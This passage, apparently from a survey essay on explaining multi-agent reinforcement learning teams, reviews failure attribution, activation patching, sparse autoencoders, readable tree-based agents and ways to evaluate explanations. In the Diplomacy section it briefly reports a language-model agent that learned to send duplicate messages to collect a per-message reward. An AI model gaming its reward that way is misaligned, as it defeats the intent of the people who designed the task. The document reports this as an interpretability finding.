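The definition of a decisive error is less precise than it looks, because it assumes that later actions are also adjusted "to ensure correctness". Suppose one agent makes a harmless spelling mistake at step 2 and another gets a calculation wrong at step 9. Correcting step 2 and everything after it would lead to success, so taken literally, the definition would make the spelling mistake the decisive error. Blaming only the earliest error also excuses an agent that was supposed to check the work and missed the mistake. A Shapley value could divide the blame between the agent that made the mistake and the one that missed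 it.

To test automatic methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labeling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Language models then searched the logs for the mistake in one of three ways. They read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain it. The best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

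Results for the exact step have since improved. *DeFA* (2026) tests the step-by-step method on the same dataset with three language models. The method found the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%, and it came within three steps of the error in about 60%. It is a simple baseline that newer methods are designed to beat. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from step to step. It reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but also finds that step accuracy remains well below agent accuracy.

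Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent while picking the wrong step. Someone repairing the system needs to know the step, since "the web-browsing agent failed" could refer to any of twenty actions.

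A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids much of the uncertainty about labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each of the 12,326 failures is known. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so results on this dataset may not carry over to real failures. *BLADE* (2026) uses both datasets and withholds the correct answer to the original task, which would often be unavailable in practice.

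Failure attribution is local, because it explains one failed run. Counting how often each agent is at fault over hundreds of failures would give a global account from logs alone. But at the accuracy of the step-by-step method, more than half the failures would be attributed to the wrong agent. Analyzing more failures would not fix this if the mistakes follow a pattern, for example if the language model tends to pick whichever agent acts first.

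## What access to the agents' internals adds

A log can show which robot failed in a run, but not what that robot would have done if a teammate had failed instead. The states a team has visited are not enough to determine how its agents choose their actions or how they would behave in other states. This is the central limit of explaining agents without access to their internals, and the main argument for examining their networks.

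### Two policies with the same records

Suppose the rescue team always finishes its mission in the same way. The ground robots remove the obstacle, the aerial robot puts out the fire, and ground robot 1 drives back to base. Two policies for ground robot 2 fit these records equally well:

| Once the obstacle is gone | Policy A: drive to base | Policy B: drive to base, unless nobody is heading for the fire |
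|---|---|---|
| **Aerial robot flies to the fire (every recorded run)** | Drives to base | Drives to base |
| **Aerial robot breaks down (no recorded run)** | Drives to base, and the fire keeps burning | Puts out the fire |

Both policies produce the same task charts and clusters, and a surrogate that fits one also fits the other. More records help only if they include a breakdown. If the aerial robot breaks down in one run in 1,000, 100 recorded runs have about a 10% chance of including a breakdown.

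Someone who can query the policy can settle the question by giving it an observation in which the aerial robot has stopped. But they have to think of that case first, and nobody can try every case. Two networks that choose the same actions in every possible state may still compute them differently, but that difference doesn't affect behavior until someone retrains or edits the networks. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps predict behavior mainly because complete testing is impossible.

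A team's joint behavior doesn't show whether it has separate decision-makers. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in feedback* that two automata responding to each other can reproduce any joint process, meaning any pattern of probabilities over two streams of actions. The proof splits each step into one automaton's action, given everything so far, and the other's reply. A log of two robots under a central controller could therefore also have come from two independent robots that watch each other. The theorem assumes that each automaton sees everything the other does, so robots with a more limited view might not be able to produce every pattern.

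### Looking inside trained networks

Poupart and colleagues argue for "direct interpretability", taking explanations straight from a trained network without redesigning it or building a readable imitation. They favor this approach mainly because developers can apply it to existing teams of agents, and because agents designed to be readable often lose performance or become impractical as tasks and teams grow. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they call their research directions "speculative".

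One of the tools they discuss is activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a network into another. For ground robot 2, it could work like this:

1. Give the network an observation in which the aerial robot is flying to the fire, and save its internal signals.
2. Do the same with an observation in which the aerial robot has broken down.
3. Repeat step 1, but replace one group of signals with the corresponding group from step 2.
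4. If the robot now heads for the fire, its choice depends on something in that group.

Step 2 alone distinguishes policy A from policy B, because it shows what the robot does after a breakdown. Patching also shows where the relevant signals are. A developer could then check whether an empty battery or a lost radio link changes the same signals. If so, the robot is likely to treat that problem like a breakdown.

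Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the outputs of interacting automata. The networks kept a separate estimate of each automaton's hidden state. When the researchers used patching to replace the estimate for one automaton with an estimate from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new combination of states.

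Separate estimates also require fewer numbers. If each of two automata has three hidden states and one of them has two possible actions, tracking every combination takes 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 numbers, while tracking the automata separately takes (3 − 1) + (3 × 2 − 1) = 7. A network that observes its teammates might therefore represent each one separately, which would make the network easier to examine. But these transformers only predicted small automata and didn't choose actions, and patching didn't work well for every process.

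Altering an agent's internal signals can also change how it acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a single agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The researchers found signals that represented the agent's plans and altered them to make it follow a different plan. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own route, depending on the layer of the network, compared with about 30% for a control that used randomly initialized probes. It worked in 56% to 81% of cases for the route of a box.

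With several agents, changing one decision also changes what the others do next. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, took this into account when they studied pairs of language-model agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. They compared a model's internal signals after messages about mutual benefit with those after self-interested messages, and called the normalized difference $d$. They then removed this component from the signals $h$ whenever an agent chose an action:

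$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

They let the game continue after each altered choice, so each agent responded to what the other had done. In both models they tested, the agents switched between actions more often without this component. A test of one isolated decision could have missed this effect. Nobody had trained these agents together for a shared reward, so the result shows that the technique can work on interacting agents, but it doesn't show what the technique would reveal in a MARL team.

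### Sparse autoencoders and relevance scores

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal signals as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something people can name. In a rescue robot, one feature might be active whenever a partner is close enough to help. Poupart and colleagues suggest using such features to group agents with similar roles.

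Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They then ran the game transcripts through a different language model, Gemma, and used a sparse autoencoder to list features of Gemma's internal activations. The method therefore requires access to Gemma's internals, but it needs only transcripts from the agent being explained.

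The features revealed a habit the researchers hadn't expected. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent in certain phases of the game, and the agent learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Another feature, for correctly ending a phase of the game, separated a successful training run from a failed one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged.

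Yan and colleagues turned groups of features into hints about how the agent's behavior had changed, then asked language models which of two text samples came from later in training. The models' answers improved significantly with 26 of the 29 hints. The hints helped people less reliably. A hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised people's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, even though it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34.

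The researchers also added ten of the hints to an untrained agent's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported t-value of 2.91 fits 20 games with the hints and 20 without, but the paper describes only ten of each. With ten, the t-value would be about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Relevance backpropagation starts from a network's output and divides it among the signals that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to score how much each pixel contributed to a single agent's decision. In general form, the relevance of unit $i$ is

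$$R_i=\sum_j q_{ij}R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the next layer and $q_{ij}$ is the share of it that goes to $i$.

Poupart and colleagues propose this as an alternative to Shapley values that takes one backward pass instead of thousands of episodes. Suppose a network combines the robots' value estimates into a team value of 5 through two internal units, with relevance 3 and 2. If the first unit's 3 points split into 2 for the aerial robot and 1 for ground robot 2, and the ground robots share the second unit's 2 points equally, the final scores are 2 for the aerial robot, 1 for ground robot 1 and 2 for ground robot 2. These scores divide an estimate rather than the reward the team earned, and they depend on the rule for setting the shares. Poupart and colleagues suggest designing special rules for teams but don't test any. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) points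 out that relevance scores, like saliency maps, highlight parts of the state without showing how a policy uses them.

### Agents designed to be readable

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training agents whose own form people can read. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, built agents from soft decision trees. Instead of choosing one branch at each test, a soft tree sends an observation down both, with different probabilities. At each node, the probability of going left is

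$$p=\sigma(w_o\cdot o+w_h\cdot h+b)$$

Here $o$ is the agent's current observation and $h$ summarizes its history. The parameters $w_o$, $w_h$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the first node gives the left branch a probability of 0.8 and the next gives its left branch 0.5, the leaf at the end gets a weight of 0.4. The tree estimates each action's value by combining its leaves according to these weights. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the trees can learn directly from rewards, without imitating a neural network.

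Another set of trees combines the agents' values into a value for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}\approx\sum_i W_iQ_i$$

The weights $W_i$ are positive, add up to 1 and change with the state. Liu and colleagues treat them as each agent's share of the credit. They offer a proof that the team value is highest when each agent picks its own best action, which lets the agents act separately after training. However, the proof treats the weights as fixed, while in the design they depend on the agents' values. Suppose two agents have values of 1 and 10 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9, for a team value of 9.1. If the first agent finds an action worth 2 and both weights shift to 0.5, the team value falls to 6.

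The trees performed about as well as neural networks in StarCraft battles. These are the average win rates in three hard scenarios:

| Agents and how their values combine | 5 marines against 6 | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 8 marines against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trees, mixing trees (MIXRTs)** | 72% | 84% | 85% |
| **Neural networks, mixing trees** | 69% | 88% | 79% |
| **Neural networks, simple sum** | 74% | 82% | 76% |

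The standard deviations were between 5 and 15 points, so most of these differences mean little. In all eight scenarios Liu and colleagues compared, MIXRTs also had at least 49% fewer parameters than QMIX. In another task, four or five agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks, and they covered 80% to 90% of them. These results count against the claim that readable designs always perform worse, at least for teams of up to ten agents.

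It is less clear how readable the agents are. Liu and colleagues point out that people can describe a shallow tree and even work through it by hand. But their agents use 32 trees of depth three, with 224 decision nodes in total, and every node weighs all the features. Deeper trees performed better but were harder to read.

The trees give some indication of which features matter. In battles with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, hiding the 10% of features rated most important cut the win rate from 100% to 41%, while hiding the 10% rated least important had no effect. With five marines against six, though, hiding the 5% rated least important cut the win rate from 63% to 49%.

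In one battle, a Zealot's credit weight also dropped to the lowest in the team when it died. In a study, 20 participants rated the helpfulness of these weights at 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for QMIX. They judged whether the weights fitted scenes from the game, so a plausible but wrong weight could also have scored well.

A weighted sum gives each agent a share but has no separate term for what two agents achieve together. *NA²Q* (2023), by an overlapping group of researchers, adds such terms for pairs and larger groups. With ten agents there are 1,023 possible groups, so the method has to leave out most of the larger ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid listing every group by using continued fractions, which are fractions inside fractions:

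$$\frac{1}{w_1\cdot Q+\dfrac{1}{w_2\cdot Q}}$$

$Q$ is the list of the agents' values, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights. The series expansion of the fraction contains products such as $Q_3Q_4$, whose coefficient shows how much agents 3 and 4 count as a pair. More layers allow larger groups, while computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

In a battle of five marines against six, the coefficients were 3.884 for agents 3 and 4 and 3.339 for agents 3 and 5, both pairs that were firing on the same enemy. Agent 1, which was retreating with little health, had a coefficient of 0.552. The method takes little computation and matched or beat most of its competitors, but its full output is long. With groups of up to four, five agents already form 30 combinations, and Xu and colleagues show only the top five.

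The reasons for each agent's own decisions also remain hidden, because the agent chooses its actions with an ordinary neural network. The coefficients show that agents 3 and 4 matter as a pair, but not why agent 3 fires. Here and in MIXRTs, the part that combines the values is used only in training, so its weights describe how the training system valued the team rather than how one deployed agent responds to another.

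### Why the prey form a herd

A study of collective behavior can explain more by combining several kinds of access. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, trained predators and prey in a simulated open space. A predator gained 1 point for touching a prey, the prey lost 1, and moving used a little energy. The prey formed herds even though nothing rewarded them for staying together.

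Mi and colleagues used SHAP to find which observations influenced the prey's movements. The position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on turning, while acceleration hardly depended on the surroundings. They then retrained the prey with some information missing. The prey still moved as a group without the directions their neighbors were facing, but not without relative positions. Since retraining creates new policies, this shows what information prey need in order to learn herding, but not necessarily what the original prey used.

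The researchers then made "Agent Response Maps". They froze the scene, placed a virtual prey that the others couldn't see at one point after another, and recorded how sharply the policy would make it turn. The maps had a sharp line along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the space according to which predator is nearest, and prey on opposite sides of the line turned in opposite directions. This suggests how individual escape leads to herding. A prey fleeing one predator crosses into another's region and turns back, so the prey gather along the line between them.

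The sharp line is weak evidence on its own. Each prey receives a list of predators ordered by distance, so the first entry switches to a different predator exactly at the boundary, and even an untrained network could respond abruptly there. The prey's movements are better evidence, because the prey stayed about 0.05 units from the boundary, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written swarm models, and returned to it after a disturbance.

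Mi and colleagues conclude that the boundary is the prey's "desired convergence target". But prey that simply turned away from the nearest predator could end up in the same place without representing the boundary. As with ground robot 2, the observed behavior fits more than one policy. Searching the network's internal signals for the boundary, as the Sokoban researchers did for plans, could help determine which policy the prey follow.

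For a cooperative task in which robots had to fill a target shape, the study mapped the output of the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest in the empty center at first, then near the edge as the center filled up. The study as a whole required a simulator, the policy's outputs, value estimates and the ability to retrain the agents, but it never examined individual weights or signals. Mapping the prey's turns required only the simulator and the policy's outputs.

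### When staying outside is better

Model-agnostic methods remain useful even if tools for interpreting networks improve. A warehouse may run robots from three makers that won't share their weights with one another, but it still has a log of what all the robots did. An outside auditor may also have the log but not the weights. And when a maker replaces its network, an autoencoder trained on the old one must be retrained, while a task chart needs only new records.

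Internals are also hard to interpret. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting them can create illusions of understanding, and that there is no known correct explanation to check the results against. If a signal changes whenever the aerial robot appears, ground robot 2 may be using it to avoid collisions, and the signal may have nothing to do with the fire.

Even a perfect account of each agent wouldn't describe how the team behaves. Suppose two robots from different makers meet in a narrow aisle, and each has learned to wait until the other has passed. An inspector might approve both networks because each rule is sensible, but the robots would block the aisle forever. Someone could predict this deadlock on paper from the two rules together, but with forty robots it's more practical to run the fleet and watch.

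The two approaches work well together when developers use internals to decide what to test and reruns to see what happens. A developer could look inside ground robot 2 for signals that change when the aerial robot stops moving. If they found one, they would have a reason to rerun the end of the mission with the aerial robot switched off and see whether the ground robot puts out the fire or drives back to base.

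## How explanations of agent teams are tested

Developers have no correct explanation to compare others with, because training leaves them with networks and a reward but no list of the agents' reasons. Switching off the aerial robot would show what ground robot 2 does next, but it wouldn't provide that explanation. Supervised learning has the same problem, since labels show which answers are right but not why a model gave them. There may also be more than one correct explanation, since a task chart and a set of Shapley values can both be accurate and have nothing in common.

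Researchers test explanations of agent teams indirectly, and a poor explanation can pass any of the tests they use. They check whether an explanation predicts new behavior, whether altering what it identifies as important changes the agents' behavior, whether the explanation method finds behavior they already know about, and whether people do better with the explanation than without it.

### Predicting new runs

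*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures fidelity as the share of states in which a readable policy and the original policy choose the same action. For a task chart, the equivalent would be the share of new episodes in which the team completes its tasks in the order shown. High fidelity on runs that the explainer hasn't used shows that the explanation generalizes, at least to similar runs.

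If a ground robot drives in 90% of steps, the explanation "it always drives" scores 90% on fidelity without mentioning any victim, obstacle or fire. A fidelity score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of the best constant guess. For a team, the score also has to cover all the agents' actions together, because an explanation can score well on each agent separately but poorly on their joint actions.

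The score also depends on the test conditions. In *xSRL* (2024), graphs that summarized a single agent's behavior matched 63.4% of its actions in normal conditions but only 42.8% when the researchers attacked the agent. A teammate's breakdown could lower the score in a similar way. Even a perfect score on ordinary runs wouldn't show whether ground robot 2 follows policy A or policy B, because the two differ only after a breakdown.

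### Changing what the explanation calls important

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes between behavioral faithfulness, which researchers can judge from recorded behavior, and mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common intervention is to remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much performance drops. Researchers can also remove those marked as unimportant, which should change performance little. Randomizing the action of the agent that EMAI rated highest was a test of this kind.

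A large drop in performance shows that performance depends on what the researchers removed, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes this dependence correctly. Suppose an explanation claims that ground robot 2 watches the aerial robot to help it. If hiding the aerial robot makes the mission fail, the result counts in the explanation's favor, even if ground robot 2 only watches the aerial robot to stay out of its way.

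A stricter test requires the explanation to predict how the agent's actions will change when the state changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAX, a method that applies this test to explanations written by a language model. FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent itself. For example, a draft about the open-world game Crafter might include the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and query the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

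Kim and colleagues scored the final explanations by having a language model turn each one into five predictions about edited states, then running the agent to see which came true. With FAX, 46% of the predictions came true, compared with 20% for the best competing method and 18% when the language model writing the explanation only reflected on its draft without testing it. The simplest language-model baseline scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of its predictions came true.

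FAX had an advantage because it selects claims by editing states, and the evaluation also edits states. The agent's real action still decides each case, so the test isn't circular. Claims about the order of events over a whole episode might do worse, however. Kim and colleagues also point out that an explanation with a few simple claims gets easier tests. Easier tests probably don't account for FAX's result, because its explanations were rated about as informative as those of the other language-model methods.

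Edits to a team's observations have to be consistent across agents. Removing the aerial robot from ground robot 2's observation but not from ground robot 1's could create a situation that never occurs, and the team's response would be weak evidence of how it normally works together.

### Finding behavior known in advance

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by starting with agents they already understand. MOHBA passed such a test when it rediscovered the labeled stages in hide-and-seek. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents, each playing the video game Ms. Pacman alone, with different rewards. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving, while the fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive. One hundred people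 then saw game states with explanations and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Video of the agent in a similar moment of its training** | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| **Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps** | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| **Statement of the next action** | 28.7% | 3.50 |
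| **Saliency map** | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video produced accuracy clearly above chance for all four goals. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. Accuracy with the forecast averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

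Researchers can also know the reward without knowing how the agents earn it. The two teams on the three hills had the same reward but climbed different hills. For a team, it would be better to give one agent a specific rule. For example, researchers could write policy B for ground robot 2 by hand and check which methods reveal that the robot fights the fire when nobody else does. A method that succeeds can find that kind of rule, but trained networks may follow messier rules that are harder to detect.

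### What people can do with an explanation

User studies are uncommon. Saulières surveyed 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and 55 included one. Many studies ask people how much they like an explanation or how well they think they understand it, but these ratings are a poor guide to how useful it is. In the Ms. Pacman study, people were right nearly twice as often with the video as with the statement of the next action, yet they rated their understanding almost the same for both.

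*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar problem with placebo explanations, which give no useful information. Users performed significantly better with useful explanations, but their survey answers didn't differ significantly between useful explanations, placebos and no explanation. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgment can reward persuasiveness, because people favor simple explanations.

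*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends testing explanations by measuring what people can do with them. Researchers can ask participants to predict an agent's next action, its goal, or what change would make it act differently. When people work alongside agents, researchers can measure the team's score, or count how often its members block each other or attempt the same task.

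People might succeed on these measures without the explanation, by guessing or by knowing the game well, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced gamers who worked with an agent averaged 114 points with explanations and 125 without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only 24 people in the explanation groups, the study can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

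### When the quiz depends on the explanation

Even objective questions can fail to test whether an explanation is true. In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, one explanation was that robot III is most likely to move when it doesn't detect victim A. Participants then saw a map and had to choose what robot III would most likely do there, "based on the explanation". Anyone who applied the explanation correctly would answer "move", even if the trained robot usually waited in that situation. The paper doesn't report running the trained robots in the quiz maps to check the answers.

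If a quiz's correct answers come from the same abstraction as the explanation, a high score shows that the explanation is readable, not that it is true. Suppose an explanation is right about the robots in 60% of cases, and people apply it correctly 90% of the time. They would score 90% on a yes-or-no quiz marked against the explanation. If the quiz were marked against the robots' real behavior, they would score 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. The second term counts the cases in which they misapply a wrong explanation and happen to be right.

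Quiz participants did much better with filtered explanations than with unfiltered ones from the same model of the team, so the filter makes the text easier to use. But some questions were about the rules of the task rather than the trained policy. The answer to "Which robots are required to remove obstacle B?", for example, would be the same for a badly trained team.

The decentralized study by Boggess and colleagues used the same wording. Here is what participants had to work out in several studies:

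| Study | Participants | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boggess and colleagues (2022), written explanations** | 116 from university mailing lists | What the explanation implies for a map |
| **Boggess and colleagues (2025), written explanations** | 21 from university mailing lists | What the explanation implies for a scene |
| ***Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*** | 30 with training in reinforcement learning | The action of the surrogate tree |
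| **Towers and colleagues** | 100 recruited online | The goal used in training |

Only the last study has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the explanation. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) comes closer to this standard for teams because it uses the agents' real decisions, including some from the StarCraft challenge. GPT-4o or one of 45 human participants reads an explanation and infers the decision. But a text that only names the decision would pass this test without explaining anything. Gyevnar and Towers point out the same risk for any quiz about the next action.

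In both studies by Boggess and colleagues, participants earned a bonus for correct answers based on the explanations, which gave them a reason to follow the explanations but no reason to question them. Neither study included a group without explanations, and the researchers created or adapted every baseline themselves. A comparison with another group's method, run by people with no stake in the result, would be a harder test.

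The participants were also mostly young people from universities. In 2022, 107 of the 116 were under 35, and the average ages in the later studies were about 23 and 24. Experienced rescue workers might ask different questions and notice different mistakes. The later summary study had 20 participants, enough to detect the large difference in correct answers. But a study of that size often misses differences smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the lack of a significant difference in most ratings isn't evidence that people found the two formats equally good.

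### A scoresheet and its verdict on the rescue team

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* provides a form that an assessor fills in about a system. The assessor records what access there is to the code, training data and developers, and whether people have received an adequate account of how the system works, how well it performs and where it fails. The assessor also lists which types of question the system's local explanations can answer.

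The assessment's most important question is about veracity, or whether explanations reflect the system's real reasoning. The assessor rates veracity "low" or "high" and records why. Explanations can be rated high if they come directly from the module that makes the decisions, or from a log of what the system did and which factors it considered. If they come from a separate proxy model, developers have to show that the proxy matches the original, for example by changing the supposed reasons in hypothetical scenarios and checking that the behavior changes.

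The assessment of the 2022 rescue team concludes that people can rely on the team's explanations because they come directly from the module that generates its behavior. Strictly, this conclusion applies only to the answers to users' questions. The form treats veracity as "not applicable" to systems without local explanations, so a system that offered only task charts would not be assessed for veracity.

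The rating is too favorable even for the answers. Boggess and colleagues derive them from a second model, built from sampled steps using predicates that a person chose, rather than from the robots' networks. This is much closer to the scoresheet's description of a proxy. The samples contain states and actions, not the factors the robots considered, so calling them a log doesn't justify the rating. People can rely on the second model as evidence that something happened, but not to explain why it happened or predict what the robots would do elsewhere.

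One test on the scoresheet could reveal the problem. The assessor looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently, although the explanation mentions only features they share. Suppose the aerial robot and a ground robot detect the victim in two scenes. They rescue the victim in the first but not in the second, because the aerial robot's battery is low then. Without a predicate for the battery, the explanation "they rescue the victim when they detect it" applies to both scenes.

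The rescue example probably contains many such pairs. Its model has 577 transitions between 63 abstract states, or about nine per state, so the same predicates often come before different joint actions or outcomes. Some of this variation may be due to chance, and rerunning the robots from the original states would show how much. This check would be more informative than choosing between "low" and "high". When the scoresheet appeared, only the researchers who designed it had used it, so it was unclear whether other assessors would reach the same verdicts.

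### Turning a behavior into a number

Tests are also hard to compare when methods explain different things. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating exactly which behavior needs an explanation. In one example, warehouse robots "play chicken", driving toward each other at high speed and swerving at the last moment. An explanation of one collision might depend too much on that collision's circumstances, while an explanation of the whole policy would include irrelevant activities such as stacking boxes. *BXRL* aims to explain the pattern that recurs over many episodes.

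BXRL stands for Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning. It defines a behavior measure as any function from policies to numbers:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

$\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that a policy shows the behavior more strongly. In practice, Rachum and colleagues compute this number by averaging over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating, the observations might be scenes in which a car is close behind another, and the measure is the average probability that the rear car doesn't slow down. If it slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three scenes, the measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4.

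The question "why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is this measure high?" Rachum and colleagues describe how researchers could adapt three existing methods to answer it. One would find the training records that raised the measure, another would use Shapley values to divide it among the features the agent observes, and the third would look for the smallest change to the policy that lowers it. They implement none of these adaptations and only show how a collision measure based on six hand-picked scenes changes during training in a driving simulator.

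BXRL therefore poses a question without providing a working method for answering it. It could still improve testing, because different methods could explain the same measured behavior. Model-agnostic methods could use less of it, because the versions based on training records and policy changes both require access to the policy's weights.

A multi-agent version would have to measure the joint policy in scenes where the agents' observations could occur at the same moment. Suppose two robots meet head-on in many scenes, and each keeps going in half of them. If one always yields when the other goes, the probability that both keep going is zero. If they decide independently, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Separate measures for the two robots would be 0.5 in both cases, so they could not be used to tell the cases apart.

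The measure could also compare scenes that differ only in what a teammate does. For ground robot 2, a useful one would be

$$m=\pi_2(\text{fight fire}\mid \text{aerial robot broken})-\pi_2(\text{fight fire}\mid \text{aerial robot flying})$$

It is 0 for policy A and 1 for policy B.

Patterns that span several actions are harder to measure. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that overtaking takes several actions at different times, and that a policy may act strangely in scenes it never visits. Whether a team clears the obstacle before it rescues the victim also depends on how the robots respond to one another. To measure this, researchers would probably have to run many episodes and count how often it happens. They could not trace the count directly through the network, an ability Rachum and colleagues value, but they could compute it without access to the network. They could then explain a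 high count by dividing it among the robots with Shapley values, using the count in place of the reward.

### A fair comparison

A comparison of task charts, clusters, surrogates, contribution scores and methods that use internals could work like this:

1. Choose several teams and give every method the same ones. Include at least one team with a hand-written rule, and record what access and how many reruns each method uses.
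2. Write the questions in advance. They should cover which robot does each task, what happens first, and what the others do if a robot fails.
3. Collect all the explanations before running the test situations, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.
4. Run the teams from new starting positions, then again with one teammate broken down or replaced. The answers come from what the teams do in these runs.
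5. Give each participant one type of explanation, a placebo or nothing, and ask for predictions. "The explanation doesn't say" should count as a separate kind of answer, not as a mistake.

The last rule matters because the methods have different purposes. A Shapley value can't show whether the obstacle or the victim comes first, so forcing a guess would make the method look wrong on a question it doesn't address. Scores for new positions and changed teammates should also stay separate. A chart made from logs may do well with new positions and badly with changed teammates, and an auditor could use that difference to judge when the chart is safe to use. The remaining robots' policies should stay fixed during the test.

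In 2025, Gyevnar and Towers named the lack of standard benchmarks as a limitation of the whole field. XRL-Bench mainly measures fidelity and stability, neither of which shows how agents respond to a changed teammate. The measures in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* can compare agents in a team, but only through their logic rules.

The closest existing benchmark is CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which Kim and colleagues published with FAX. It tests every explanation method on the same three policies and 41 scenarios, and checks predictions against the policies' actions in edited states. But it covers only one agent at a time, and a language model makes the predictions instead of people. There doesn't seem to be a similar benchmark for teams that includes a changed teammate.
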